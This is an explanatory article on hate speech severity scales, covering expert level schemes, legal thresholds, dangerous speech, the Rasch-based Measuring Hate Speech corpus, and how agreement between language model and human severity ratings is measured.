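# Hate speech severity scales and how language models rate severity

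## What a severity scale adds to a yes-or-no label

Hate speech is expression that demeans people, or stirs up hatred, discrimination or violence against them, because of a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion, sex or sexual orientation. The definition in the Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022), a recommendation to the organisation's member states, is wide enough to cover both an insulting remark about a nationality and a public call to kill people of that nationality. Researchers who build software to detect hate speech have mostly labelled texts as either hateful or not. Those who use a severity scale record how extreme a hateful text is, from a mild insult to a call for mass killing. Some of them call severity "intensity".

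Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have made severity ratings easy to get. Anyone can give a model ten thousand comments and a list of severity levels and receive a number for each comment. It is harder to find out whether those numbers match the ones people would give, partly because a match can be defined in more than one way.

A binary labeller gives the same "yes" to hateful comments that differ widely in severity. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, illustrate the range with comments from social media. Near the mild end is prejudice, as when a commenter notes that some people are Arabs, as if that explained everything about them. Next comes hostility, which includes slurs and insults, such as telling an immigrant to learn the language and calling them useless. Dehumanization denies that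 the targets are human, as when a commenter compares them to cockroaches. Threats come next, such as a promise to hang a member of the group. At the far end is support for killing the group as a whole, such as a demand that every member of one ethnic group in a city be deported or killed.

### Choosing a response

A moderator who has decided that a comment breaks the rules still has to decide what to do about it. Goldman (2021), in *Content Moderation Remedies*, lists about three dozen responses that internet services have used, including a warning screen in front of the post, a temporary freeze on posting, removal, closure of the account and a report to the police. Goldman argues that the response should be proportionate to the violation, and pictures severity as a spectrum from 0 to 100. A service automatically removes posts that reach some threshold *x* and takes milder measures below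 it, which get stronger as posts get closer to *x*. A yes-or-no label isn't enough for this, because it doesn't show where a post falls on the spectrum. Yet Singhal and Joshi (2026), in *When Words Wear Masks*, find that moderation systems still rely mostly on binary removal decisions.

The platforms' written rules are more graded than a yes-or-no label. Meta's *Violence and Incitement* policy sorts threats into high, middle and low severity. Meta removes threats of potentially lethal violence whoever the target is. It removes threats of serious injury against public figures only when the threats are credible, and it bars threats of low-severity violence only against some targets, including children and people threatened because of a protected characteristic. When Meta believes there is a genuine risk of physical harm, it also works with the police. Under *Our approach to policy development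 and enforcement philosophy*, X normally begins by showing users the offending post and explaining the rule, and it suspends an account immediately only for egregious violations.

The Council of Europe reserves criminal law for the most serious expressions and civil or administrative law for a less serious tier, and it recommends education and counter-speech for offensive expression below both. *Annotating for Hate Speech* (2020) describes a four-point scale on which most current legislation appears to cover only the upper two points, although annotators may well apply the everyday term "hate speech" to the lower two. Two annotators can therefore agree on how severe a comment is and still give it opposite labels, because one applies the legal definition and the other the everyday one. A binary dataset would record this as a disagreement about the comment.

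Posts at the top of a severity scale may have to be referred to the police. Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Germany's federal criminal police, the BKA, list "hate crime including hate speech" among the five fields of crime on their reporting portal. It is still unsettled which offences the duty covers. The European Commission's *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) describes a seven-week consultation on that question and on how the process works.

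A severity score for the text would not settle such a referral by itself. The Council of Europe's list of factors includes the speaker's intent and standing, the audience, and how imminent the harm is, and much of that lies outside the text. Singhal and Joshi raise a related objection, that a single spectrum of hatefulness mixes up why somebody wrote a post with the harm it may do, so one number cannot show how a malicious threat differs from an ignorant slight. They labelled 3,296 posts separately for intent and for impact. Their objection is a fair reason not to base a decision on severity alone, but a weaker reason not to measure severity, since a moderator who knows the intent still needs to know whether the post is an insult or a call to kill. Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online* that researchers and platforms already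 rank harms, mostly without writing the ranking down.

### Watching for escalation, and comparing

In *Classifying and Identifying the Intensity of Hate Speech* (2020), an essay for the US Social Science Research Council, Babak Bahador makes the case for monitoring hostile speech early. Bahador argues that hostility toward a group usually starts with talk of "us" and "them", moves on to blaming the whole group for what a few members did, and then to calling its members lazy or dishonest. Dehumanization and incitement usually come later. Much of the early talk falls short of the usual definitions of hate speech, so an observer who counts only hate speech will miss it. Comparisons to vermin, which speakers made about the Tutsi in Rwanda before and during the 1994 genocide, come after this early period.

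The argument is plausible, but the SSRC essay does not test whether a rise on the scale comes before violence. Bahador also concedes that decades of research have largely debunked the idea that media can easily sway the masses, and treats escalating speech mainly as a sign of underlying political change.

*Exploring Boundaries and Intensities in Offensive and Hate Speech* (Ayele, Jalew and colleagues, 2024) shows how wide a range of severity one "hate" label can cover. Five native speakers rated each of about 8,300 Amharic tweets, most of them about Ethiopia's ethnic and political conflicts, and scored hateful ones from 1 to 5. Of the 4,825 tweets with any hatefulness score, 72% averaged below 3, 17% averaged from 3 to just under 4, and 11% averaged 4 or more. Ayele and colleagues name these bands "early warning", "dehumanization" and "violence and incitement". These names call for some caution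 because the bands depend only on average scores, so a tweet can fall in the "dehumanization" band without comparing anyone to an animal. The lowest band also starts at 0.2, the average when one rater gives a 1 and the other four see no hate, so some of that 72% probably reflects disagreement rather than mildness.

A yes-or-no label can also hide changes in severity over time. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaigning nonprofit, analysed nearly eight million Facebook comments aimed at 100 members of the US Congress, from the six months before and the six months after Meta loosened its moderation in 2025. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen* (2026) reports that abusive comments as a whole tripled. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that violent threats quadrupled while harassment somewhat more than doubled. (Meta responded that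 the prevalence of hateful conduct on its platforms did not increase during 2025.) With only one label for abuse, an analyst would see the tripling but not that threats had grown faster than the rest. These categories are kinds of abuse rather than levels on a scale, and the targets were politicians, but a yes-or-no hate speech label can hide a change in severity in the same way. It can also hide differences between groups. If two minorities each receive a hundred hateful comments a day, their binary counts are identical even if one gets mostly insults and the other mostly threats.

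### Levels, distances and comparisons

Most severity scales are ordinal, which means that their levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. The step from insult to dehumanization, for example, might be much smaller than the step from dehumanization to threat. On an interval scale, such as temperature in degrees, equal differences in score mean equal differences in the thing measured. Kennedy and colleagues used a Rasch model, a statistical model of raters' answers, to build an interval scale out of ordinal ratings.

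The difference between interval and ordinal scales matters when someone averages ratings. If one group's comments score 1 and 5, and another's score 3 and 3, both average 3. On an interval scale, the groups are equally severe on average, but on an ordinal scale the match depends on which numbers were assigned to the levels. Ayele and colleagues' averages of five-point ratings depend on the steps being about equal, as do many other averages in this field.

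A rater, human or machine, can also either score each text on its own (pointwise rating) or see two texts and pick the more severe (pairwise comparison). With pairwise comparison, raters don't have to agree on what a "4" is. But the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five comments to 499,500 for a thousand, so researchers have to sample. And because the worse of two mild remarks is still mild, a comparison doesn't show whether either text is bad enough to remove.

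### Three ways to match people

A model can agree with people on the order of texts by severity, on the level each text gets, or on which side of the cut-off for action each text falls. Only the last matters to a moderator with a single removal rule. A model can succeed at one of these and fail at another, as an invented example with five comments shows. People place the comments at levels 1 to 5 of a six-level scale, and two models also rate them.

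| Comment | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| S | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 4 |

Model A gets no level right, but its order is perfect. Model B gets three levels right and swaps the two worst comments.

The usual measure of order is the Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order). With *n* texts and no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)), where Σ*d*² is the sum of the squared differences between each text's two ranks. Model A has no rank differences, so it scores 1. Model B has two differences of one rank each, so it scores 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

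For levels, researchers often use weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalizes large misses more than small ones. The penalty is usually the square of the gap between the two levels. Kappa is 1 minus the ratio of the average penalty to the average expected if the two sets of ratings were paired at random. Model A's average penalty is 1, compared with 5 expected by chance, so its kappa is 0.8. Model B's is 0.4, compared with 4, so its kappa is 0.9. Model B therefore does better on levels, although Model A does better on order.

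Suppose a service removes comments at level 4 and also refers them to the police at level 5. Going by people's ratings, it should remove S and T and refer only T. Model A removes one comment too many and refers one too many. Model B removes the right two but, despite its higher kappa, refers S to the police instead of T, the worst of the five comments. An engineer could make Model A perfect by subtracting 1 from all its ratings, but no relabelling of levels would fix Model B, because it rates S above T.

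Krippendorff's alpha, like kappa, is 1 minus observed disagreement divided by chance disagreement, but it handles any number of raters and allows missing ratings. A value of 1 means full agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kennedy and colleagues note that alpha is typically lower for hate speech than for simpler judgments, such as whether a text is positive or negative, but they do not consider this a fatal problem. Raters differ in strictness, meaning how much it takes before they mark a text as hateful, so two perfectly consistent raters of different strictness should give different answers about the same comment. Model A is consistent but less strict than the human raters.

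High agreement can also mislead, because models can share a way of using a scale that differs from how it was meant to work. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models use five-step scales to answer survey questions about comments. The models agreed well on the question about violence, with an alpha of 0.758, but the steps of that scale were out of order. The threshold for a stronger answer was not reliably higher than the threshold for the weaker answer below it.

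Model B's kind of error is also easy to miss in a large sample. Swapping the top two comments lowers the Spearman correlation by 0.1 in a sample of five, but by almost nothing in a sample of five thousand. Suppose a model ranks 90% of the five thousand comments exactly as people do but reverses the order of the most severe 10%, so that the worst comment is ranked as the mildest of the top five hundred. The Spearman correlation is still 0.998, because reversing the top fraction *f* of a large sample lowers it by about 2*f*³. Most readers would take 0.998 for near-perfect agreement, even though the model has reversed the order of the comments for which a service might call the police.

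Sachdeva and Boudol built one severity scale from people's ratings and another from language models' ratings. The two scales put comments in much the same order, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. But relative to the milder questions in the survey, it took a much more severe comment for the models than for people to answer yes on dehumanization, violence and genocide. An overall correlation is therefore not enough to tell whether models that rate severity keep the human order, or where in the range they depart from it.

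## Level schemes written by experts

The most direct way to make a severity scale is to define the levels and justify their order before anyone rates a text. This requires deciding what makes one text worse than another. Experts disagree about that, so a comment near the top of one scheme can fall near the bottom of another.

### Bahador's six levels

Babak Bahador drew up a six-level scale from an analysis of US news media and the academic literature. His *Monitoring Hate Speech in the US Media* (2019) separates what speakers say about a group from what they urge their own side to do about it.

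| Level | What speakers say about the group | What they urge their own side to do |
|---|---|---|
| 6. Death | It kills, has killed or will kill | Kill its members |
| 5. Violence | It assaults, tortures or otherwise hurts people | Hurt its members, or wish them harm or death |
| 4. Demonizing and dehumanizing | Its members are rats, monsters or a cancer | (none) |
| 3. Negative character | Its members are stupid, crazy or thieves | (none) |
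| 2. Negative actions | It stole something or treated people badly | Protest against it or vote it out |
| 1. Disagreement | It is wrong | Challenge its ideas or change its mind |

At level 1, the speaker objects to the group's ideas, and at level 2, to its actions. "They stole" belongs at level 2 and "they are thieves" at level 3, because an action may happen only once while a trait seems permanent. Dehumanization is an extreme form of negative character, but Bahador gives it its own level because speakers have often used it to justify political violence. Calling a group a cancer, for example, can make destroying it seem beneficial.

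The line between levels 5 and 6 depends on whether the killing is literal. Bahador places metaphorical death wishes at level 5, partly because research suggests that violent metaphors can increase support for violence. Ambiguous words such as "stop" and "defeat" stay at level 2 unless the context clearly refers to violence.

Bahador sorts the levels into three groups: early warning (1 to 3), dehumanization and demonization (4), and violence and incitement (5 and 6). Early warning is "typically not considered hate speech", according to *The Model*, a web page of the Media and Peacebuilding Project, the research group Bahador directs. It includes disagreeing with a group, which people do all the time, and ordinary political acts such as voting a group out of office (level 2). Bahador sees nothing wrong with disagreement in principle, but worries that disagreeing with a whole group treats its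 members as if they all held the same beliefs.

Besides the argument that hostile speech tends to escalate, there is a practical reason to monitor these levels. Bahador (2023), in *Monitoring hate speech and the limits of current definition*, points out that organising a response to hate speech takes time. By the time dehumanization and incitement have taken hold, it may be too late for peaceful prevention.

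An observer who started at level 4 would have missed most of the cases in the 2019 study. Bahador and colleagues took seven days of transcripts from 20 popular American political shows, half conservative and half liberal. Their software searched for negative keywords close to the names of groups, using lists that grew to 5,451 keywords and 289 groups. Analysts had already given each keyword a level, and a coder then read the passage to decide whether the keyword applied to the group. Bahador later reported that levels 4 to 6 made up less than 5% of the cases, and levels 2 and 3 made up the vast majority.

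Because the scale is so sensitive, it also covers a great deal of legitimate speech. Bahador counts professions and countries as groups, so the study includes hostile speech aimed at journalists and the media, which made up about half of the total. A monitor that records harsh criticism of the press as early-stage hate speech could be useful to a government that wants less criticism of itself. The SSRC essay warns against using such monitoring to limit legitimate dissent.

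The essay describes the levels as steps in "escalating advocacy of deadly violence", but a speaker can reach the top level, 6, by describing a group as killers, without advocating anything. Someone who truthfully accuses another group of a massacre would therefore score as high as someone who calls for one. Bahador objects to news phrases such as "the U.S. bombed this" because they blame a country for what its military did. Read literally, the scale puts that phrase at level 5 or 6, well above a racial slur.

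### Legal thresholds

Lawyers start from a different question, which is when the state may punish a speaker. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, obliges states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence. In October 2012, experts convened by the UN human rights office (OHCHR) met in Morocco and adopted guidance on where that threshold lies. OHCHR's *Rabat Plan of Action* (2013) reserves it for "the most severe and deeply felt form of opprobrium" and proposes six factors for courts to consider:

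- **Context:** the social and political situation when the speaker made the statement.
- **Speaker:** the speaker's standing with the audience.
- **Intent:** whether the speaker meant to incite. Negligence and recklessness are not enough.
- **Content and form:** among other things, how provocative and direct the words were.
- **Extent:** how public the speech was, how often the speaker repeated it and how many people it reached.
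- **Likelihood:** whether there was a reasonable probability that the speech would lead to action against the group. Nobody has to have acted on it.

Only one of the six criteria is mainly about the words. United Nations guidance for its field staff adds that a statement must meet all six to be severe enough for a criminal offence. The test therefore doesn't rank statements below that threshold, whether they fail one criterion or five.

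Below the criminal threshold, the plan has the same two tiers as the Council of Europe's later recommendation, one for speech that may warrant civil or administrative sanctions and one for speech that is merely worrying. But the six factors mark only the upper boundary of these tiers. For restrictions on speech that falls short of incitement, the United Nations guidance requires a basis in law, a legitimate aim, and necessity and proportionality. These conditions limit what the state can do, but they don't measure how hateful the speech is.

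The Council of Europe's *Toolkit for analysing a case of hate speech* (which carries a disclaimer that it represents only its author's views) breaks the Rabat factors into 30 smaller questions to make them easier to apply. Most of the questions have answers in order of severity. For the speaker's status, the order from least to most severe is regular citizen, political figure, public figure or influencer, educator, and public servant. Public servants rank above politicians because they have a duty not to discriminate, whereas politicians are supposed to voice their constituents' views. On this question, speech by a town clerk is therefore rated as more severe than speech by a party leader with a far larger following.

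The toolkit has separate questions about credibility and influence, and an evaluator could reasonably give those more weight than status. It has no rule for combining the 30 answers, so two evaluators who agree on all of them could still put a case in different tiers. One question covers the effects the speech has already had, and a single listener acting on it is enough for the most severe answer, so a speech's severity can increase after it is given.

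### Grading by the chance of violence

Susan Benesch coined the term "dangerous speech" after noticing that leaders in many countries used similar language in the months and years before mass violence. The Dangerous Speech Project's practical guide defines it as expression that can increase the risk that an audience will condone or commit violence against members of another group. Benesch (2023) argues in *Dangerous speech* that people find it hard to agree on what is offensive but easy to agree that mass violence between groups should be prevented.

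Speech can be more or less dangerous, and an analyst estimates how dangerous it is from the message, the audience, the speaker, the medium, and the social and historical context. Only an inflammatory message and a susceptible audience are essential for speech to be dangerous. An anonymous leaflet can be dangerous, but even the most inflammatory message is unlikely to inspire violence in people who are not susceptible.

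The Dangerous Speech Project takes almost the opposite approach to Bahador's list of keywords with levels attached. It says nobody can make a list of dangerous words, because the same words can be inflammatory in one setting and harmless in another. After Kenya's election in December 2007, members of one ethnic group called another "madoadoa", or spots, which had to be removed. A coder who didn't know the situation might not recognize the word as dangerous. Much of the trial of Rwandan media executives after the 1994 genocide likewise concerned ambiguous language rather than explicit encouragement to kill.

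The two approaches agree about accusations of murder. Dangerous speech often includes a claim that the other group is about to attack, which makes violence look like self-defence. In 1992, 17 months before the genocide, the Rwandan politician Léon Mugesera told a Hutu audience that their enemies wanted only to exterminate them. The sentence doesn't call for any action, yet the Dangerous Speech Project treats it as a classic case, and it reaches level 6 on Bahador's scale. This is the best defence of Bahador's decision to score accusations of killing alongside calls for it, though it doesn't address accusations that are true.

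Monitors in a project called Umati used Benesch's framework before Kenya's 2013 election. Coders rated the speaker's influence and how inflammatory the text was, each from 1 to 3, and classed each statement as offensive, moderately dangerous or very dangerous. Benesch thinks the two ratings may have made coders more consistent but gives no agreement figure, and concedes they were of limited use when the speaker was unknown, as online speakers often are. In one case a coder marked "I hate Raila" as dangerous. Benesch objected that it was about one politician, Raila Odinga, and mentioned no group. The coder replied that in Kenya at that time, anyone who said it was also saying they hated the Luo, Odinga's ethnic group.

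The weakness of the approach is that nobody can check the grades. The Dangerous Speech Project calls them educated guesses because there is generally no way to know whether a given speech caused violence.

### A president and a nobody

Suppose a country has just had a week of deadly clashes between northerners and southerners. The president, a southerner, says on national radio, "Northerners have never been loyal to this country." The same evening, an anonymous user with nine followers posts, "We should kill every northerner."

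Bahador's scale puts the president's sentence at level 3, because disloyalty is a character trait, and the post at level 6. The speaker's identity doesn't affect the level, so each sentence would keep its level if the two speakers swapped sentences.

Under the Rabat test, the president's sentence does well on context, speaker and extent, and perhaps on likelihood. But it calls for no action, and a prosecutor would have to prove intent. The post does well on content and probably on intent, but the user has no standing, hardly any audience and little chance of setting anything off. If all six factors are necessary, neither is criminal incitement, and the test gives no way of telling which is worse. (The post might still break an ordinary law against threats.)

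An analyst of dangerous speech would probably rank the president higher, because listeners are frightened, the president is as influential as anyone in the country, and a charge of disloyalty that week is inflammatory enough to matter. Umati's two questions alone would not determine the order, since the president might score 3 for influence and 1 for content, and the user 1 for influence and 3 for content. The order also depends on the audience. If someone forwarded the user's post to a southern militia, the post could become the more dangerous of the two while staying at level 6 on Bahador's scale.

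So a mild sentence from a powerful speaker can rank as more severe than an explicit call to kill, but only in a scheme that takes the setting into account. A rater who sees only the text, whether a person or a language model, can apply something like Bahador's levels, but would have to guess at the speaker and the audience to apply the other two schemes.

All three schemes have trouble rating a vicious slur that contains no threat. Bahador's scale puts it at level 3, alongside "stupid" and "fake", unless it also likens people to animals or demons. Level 3 is below any call to punch someone. The Dangerous Speech Project grades only speech that harms its targets by turning others against them, not speech that directly humiliates or frightens them, so it may not grade a slur that only the target hears. The Rabat plan lists the cruelty of a statement among the possible signs of severity, but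 a cruel insult that incites nobody still fails the plan's test.

*Annotating for Hate Speech* describes a four-point scale by the sociologist Anthony Cortese that handles slurs differently. Its levels, from 1 to 4, are unintentional discrimination, conscious discrimination, inciting hatred and inciting violence. A deliberate slur is at level 2, and an outdated word that the speaker doesn't know is offensive is at level 1. Raters therefore have to work out what the speaker knew and meant, which is often harder than judging the words. Even a deliberate slur ranks below every kind of incitement, so someone who thinks the worst speech is whatever hurts its targets most would need another scale.

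### How well coders agree

If experts have described their levels clearly, different coders should put the same comment at the same level. There is surprisingly little evidence on whether they do.

The Amharic study by Ayele and colleagues is the largest discussed here, but it doesn't quite test Bahador's levels, because the researchers adapted the names of their bands from Bahador's three groups only after the raters had scored the tweets from 1 to 5. The raters had guidelines, practical training and a pilot round. Their agreement was 0.49 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for several raters, and all five chose the same category (hate, offensive, normal or indeterminate) for 39% of the tweets. Ayele and colleagues report no separate agreement figure for the severity scores.

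Tweets that all five raters called hateful had an average severity of 3.56, compared with 2.48 for tweets that a majority called hateful. Much of this gap may be arithmetic, because raters who see no hate in a tweet lower its average. If three raters give a tweet a 4 and two see no hate in it, it averages only 2.4. Better evidence that people agree more about severe hate comes from a 2019 study by Salminen and colleagues, which *Annotating for Hate Speech* cites. Raters in that study scored comments from 1 to 4 for hatefulness and agreed more at the two ends of the scale than in the middle.

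Ayele and colleagues also merged their ratings into one scale from 0 to 10, with offensive tweets at 1 to 5 and hateful tweets at 6 to 10. This assumes that every hateful tweet is more severe than every offensive one, so a tweet that threatens an individual with violence can score at most 5, while the mildest hostility toward an ethnic group scores 6. The best language models they trained on these scores reached a Pearson correlation of 0.80 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Some of that success may come from telling offensive tweets from hateful ones, which is easier than grading severity within either category.

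In *Hate Speech Forms and Implications in English and Kurdish Social Media*, Faiq and Noori (2022) applied Bahador's six levels directly to 15 English and 15 Kurdish comments on matching Facebook news posts. Eleven of the English comments were at level 3, and only one was dehumanizing or demonizing. In the Kurdish comments they found 17 instances of hostile speech, eight of them dehumanizing or demonizing and five at level 3. They do not report intercoder agreement, and 15 comments per language are far too few to support a conclusion about how Kurdish and English speakers express hate.

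The levels may also not carry over from one language to another. One of the Kurdish words that Faiq and Noori counted as dehumanizing means "donkey". If commenters use it to mean "stupid", it belongs at level 3, and the difference between the languages shrinks. The Dangerous Speech Project makes the more general point that a speaker can compare someone to an animal without making violence against them more acceptable.

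Coders can rate the word "terrorist" very differently. One tweet in the Amharic study reads, in translation, "The terrorist Oromo-led government". All five raters gave it a 4, which is in the band Ayele and colleagues call "violence and incitement", although the tweet doesn't incite anything. Faiq and Noori classify "terrorists" as negative character, at level 3. Under Bahador's rules, a coder could defend a 5 or even a 6, since the word accuses the group of violence.

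More detailed instructions may help annotators agree. *Annotating for Hate Speech* compared a yes-or-no label with a scheme of several layers that avoids the term "hate speech". Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement, was 0.54 with the yes-or-no label and 0.69 with the layered scheme. This was a small pilot, though, and kappas for different sets of categories are not strictly comparable.

Fact-checkers in a project led by the anthropologist Sahana Udupa had more trouble. They sorted posts as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and one of them objected that every extreme post was dangerous in the broad sense. Udupa (2023) reports in *Extreme Speech* that further discussion clarified "dangerous", but the fact-checkers still found it hard to separate derogatory from exclusionary speech. The team then listed which targets belonged under each label. Hostility toward politicians or the established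 media could count as derogatory but not as exclusionary, so the boundary came to depend on the target as well as on how harsh the words were.

Even perfect agreement among coders would not prove that the levels are in the right order. Coders could all put "rats" at level 4 and "they tortured people" at level 5 without thinking the second is worse. Kennedy and colleagues also began with levels they had argued for in advance, but they then checked them against people's ratings.

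## Scales estimated from annotators' ratings

In *Constructing interval variables via faceted Rasch measurement and multitask deep learning*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) asked raters ten short questions about each comment, such as whether it insults a group or calls for violence, rather than asking them to place it at a level. A statistical model then combined the answers into a score. This let the researchers check whether comments they had picked as examples of a higher level got higher scores. The resulting Measuring Hate Speech corpus contains 50,070 social media comments rated by 11,143 people.

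### Eight levels and ten questions

Like Bahador, the researchers started with levels. They put support for genocide at the top and treated lesser kinds of hate speech as steps toward it. Unlike Bahador, they extended the scale below neutral, to speech that defends or supports a group. They later estimated the scores in the last column from the raters' answers.

| Level | Kind of speech | Example | Score |
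|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Genocidal | Everyone in one ethnic group in a city should be deported or killed | 2.69 |
| 4 | Violence | A promise to hang a member of the group | 2.55 |
| 3 | Dehumanization | The targets are cockroaches | 1.51 |
| 2 | Hostility | A "useless" immigrant should learn the language | 1.18 |
| 1 | Bias | They are Arabs, which explains everything | 0.90 |
| 0 | Neutral | Someone should get a job and try to be a better person | −0.50 |
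| −1 | Counterspeech | A Muslim is very unlikely to shoot you in America | −0.82 |
| −2 | Supportive | A bisexual commenter offers to listen to anyone who needs a friend | −2.99 |

The 2020 paper put the bottom two levels in the opposite order, with counterspeech at −2, but the scores of these two examples fit the newer order better. *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) also leaves out the bias level, and describes ten comments that served as clear examples of each of the remaining seven levels. These 70 comments are the reference set.

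Raters judged each comment on ten items without seeing the levels. They first rated how negative or positive the comment was, then marked which identity groups it was about, if any. They also rated how far they agreed that it insulted the group, humiliated it, dehumanized it, called for violence against it, or called for the deliberate killing of a large number of its members. Three more items covered how respectful the comment was, whether it attacked or defended the group, and whether it described the group as inferior or superior. These nine items each had five possible answers. For the tenth, raters read a definition of hate speech and answered yes, no or unclear.

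The survey software underlined known slurs, and a rater who moved the mouse over one saw a note that the word might be a slur against a particular group. This helped raters who didn't know the more obscure slurs. It may also have made them rate comments with slurs more harshly.

### Choosing comments and linking raters

Less than 1% of online comments are hate speech by a yes-or-no standard, so a random sample would have given raters very little to grade. Kennedy and colleagues collected English comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit between March and August 2019. They used 4,000 comments from a pilot study to train two small models, which estimated whether a comment was about an identity group and how hateful it was. They then used these estimates to sample heavily from comments about a group that looked hateful, very hateful or not hateful at all, and lightly from comments that looked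 neutral or irrelevant. They didn't filter by slurs, because a model trained on the result might have learned to detect only slurs. The corpus therefore has a much higher share of hate speech than the platforms had, and researchers would have to reweight the comments to estimate how common hate speech was.

The next problem was to separate the effects of rater strictness and comment severity. Suppose three people rate one batch of five comments, three other people rate a second batch, and the first batch gets milder ratings. Kennedy, von Vacano and colleagues (2020), in slides for a talk on the project, point out that the first batch may be milder or its raters may be stricter. No statistical model can separate these two explanations, because the two groups rated no comments in common.

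Each rater got 26 comments, six of them from the reference set. The other 20 came in overlapping batches so that four people would rate each comment. Every reference comment received between 500 and 1,200 ratings. If someone rates these comments more mildly than other raters, the model can attribute the difference to strictness and adjust for it when scoring that rater's other 20 comments. The overlap connects the whole corpus, with any two raters joined by a chain of at most six links, each between a rater and a comment they rated.

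The reference comments also helped to identify careless raters. At least six comments in every batch targeted a group, but a cluster of raters found a target in only about one comment out of 26. A rater who reported no target could skip most of the questions. Kennedy and colleagues excluded anyone who found a target in fewer than 20% of the comments, and anyone whose answers were much more random or much more predictable than expected under the model. After further checks, including one for people who finished too quickly, 7,619 of the 11,143 raters remained. According to UC Berkeley's *Measuring Hate Speech*, the public release has 39,565 comments and 7,912 raters.

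### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed the original model for tests, where a pupil's chance of a right answer depends on the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. John Linacre extended it in the late 1980s to performances scored by judges. In the hate speech version, a comment takes the place of the pupil, and its severity takes the place of ability. Suppose a rater is choosing between two neighbouring answers to an item, *k* and the next less hateful one, *k* − 1. The model is:

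log (probability of *k* / probability of *k* − 1) = comment severity − item difficulty − rater strictness − threshold *k*

The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds of the more hateful answer, so the unit of everything on the right is the logit. The four terms are:

- **Comment severity:** the score the researchers want. A more severe comment raises the odds of the more hateful answer on every item.
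- **Item difficulty:** how hateful a comment must be before raters tend to give the more hateful answers to this item. It should be higher for genocide than for insult.
- **Rater strictness:** how much it takes before this rater gives the more hateful answers. The Rasch literature calls it the rater's "severity".
- **Threshold *k*:** how much harder or easier it is to reach answer *k* from the answer below it than the item's overall difficulty would suggest. Each item has its own thresholds, so the step from "agree" to "strongly agree" can be larger for one item than for another.

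In an invented example with yes-or-no items, a comment has a severity of 2, and the threshold and the rater's strictness are both 0. If the insult item has a difficulty of −1, the log-odds of a yes are 2 − (−1) = 3. Log-odds of *x* correspond to a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−*x*), which here is 0.95. If the genocide item has a difficulty of 3, the log-odds are −1 and the probability is 0.27. For a rater who is stricter by 1, the log-odds are 2 for the insult item and −2 for the genocide item.

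| | Yes to insult | Yes to genocide |
|---|---|---|
| Rater with strictness 0 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| Rater with strictness 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

The researchers have the raters' answers and must estimate severity from them. Suppose the rater with strictness 0 says yes to insult and no to genocide. The best estimate of the comment's severity is the value at which the expected number of yeses from the two items is exactly one. That value is 1, where the probabilities of a yes are 0.88 and 0.12. If the stricter rater gives the same two answers, the estimate is 2, because a stricter rater is less likely to say yes to the same comment. In practice, the researchers estimate the values for all the comments, items and raters at once.

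Here, the estimate depends only on the number of yeses. If a rater with strictness 0 says no to insult and yes to genocide, the estimate is again 1, although the model gives that pair of answers a probability of only about 1%. Such a pattern shows up as poor fit between the model and the rater or item, but it doesn't change the comment's score.

### Merging answers

On an item with five answers, the thresholds should rise, so that moving a rater from "agree" to "strongly agree" takes a more severe comment than moving one from "neither" to "agree". On several items, the thresholds didn't work as intended. Sachdeva and Boudol recount that the corpus's creators reduced the genocide item from five answers to two after finding that its thresholds were badly calibrated for human raters. Raters had trouble with this item because a comment either calls for the killing of a large number of people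 or it doesn't, so one rater may choose "agree" where another chooses "strongly agree" without seeing anything different in the comment.

The next table shows how many answers Sachdeva and colleagues report before and after merging, and the difficulties Kennedy and colleagues estimated.

| Item | Answers before | Answers after | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 5 | 5 | −2.62 |
| Respect | 5 | 5 | −2.26 |
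| Attack or defend | 5 | 4 | −1.10 |
| Insult | 5 | 4 | −0.94 |
| Status | 5 | 2 | −0.51 |
| Dehumanize | 5 | 2 | 0.61 |
| Humiliate | 5 | 3 | 0.63 |
| Hate speech | 3 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Violence | 5 | 2 | 2.22 |
| Genocide | 5 | 2 | 3.11 |

Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.5 for every item before the merging. It rose for every item afterwards, most for status, dehumanization and violence.

The drawback is that the questionnaire is least detailed at the severe end. Sentiment and respect, the easiest items, keep all five answers, while violence and genocide have two each. Once a rater has given the most hateful answer to everything else, only two yes-or-no answers are left to separate a vicious insult from a call for mass killing. The scale also can't rank calls for mass killing, for example by how specific or urgent they are.

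### Did the levels come out in order?

The mean score of the reference comments rose with every level, and the items' order of difficulty was roughly what Kennedy and colleagues had predicted. But hostility was close to dehumanization, and violence was close to genocide, so Kennedy and colleagues suggest that it might be better to merge each pair. Some comments also seemed to belong one level higher or lower than the researchers had placed them.

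This is a problem for schemes like Bahador's, which give dehumanization its own level well above insults. In the raters' answers, the large step comes between dehumanization and violence. The examples in the first table follow the same pattern, with steps of 0.33 logits from hostility to dehumanization, 1.04 from dehumanization to violence, and 0.14 from violence to genocide. Averaging the level numbers treats all three steps as equal.

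The check is real, but it doesn't show that people think genocidal comments are worse than dehumanizing ones, because nobody asked the raters which comments were worse. The genocide item has the highest difficulty because raters answer yes to it for few comments, and those comments tend to get hateful answers on the easier items too. A rare feature that usually appears with all the milder ones is a plausible sign of severity, but the judgment that genocide is the most severe comes from the researchers who wrote the questions.

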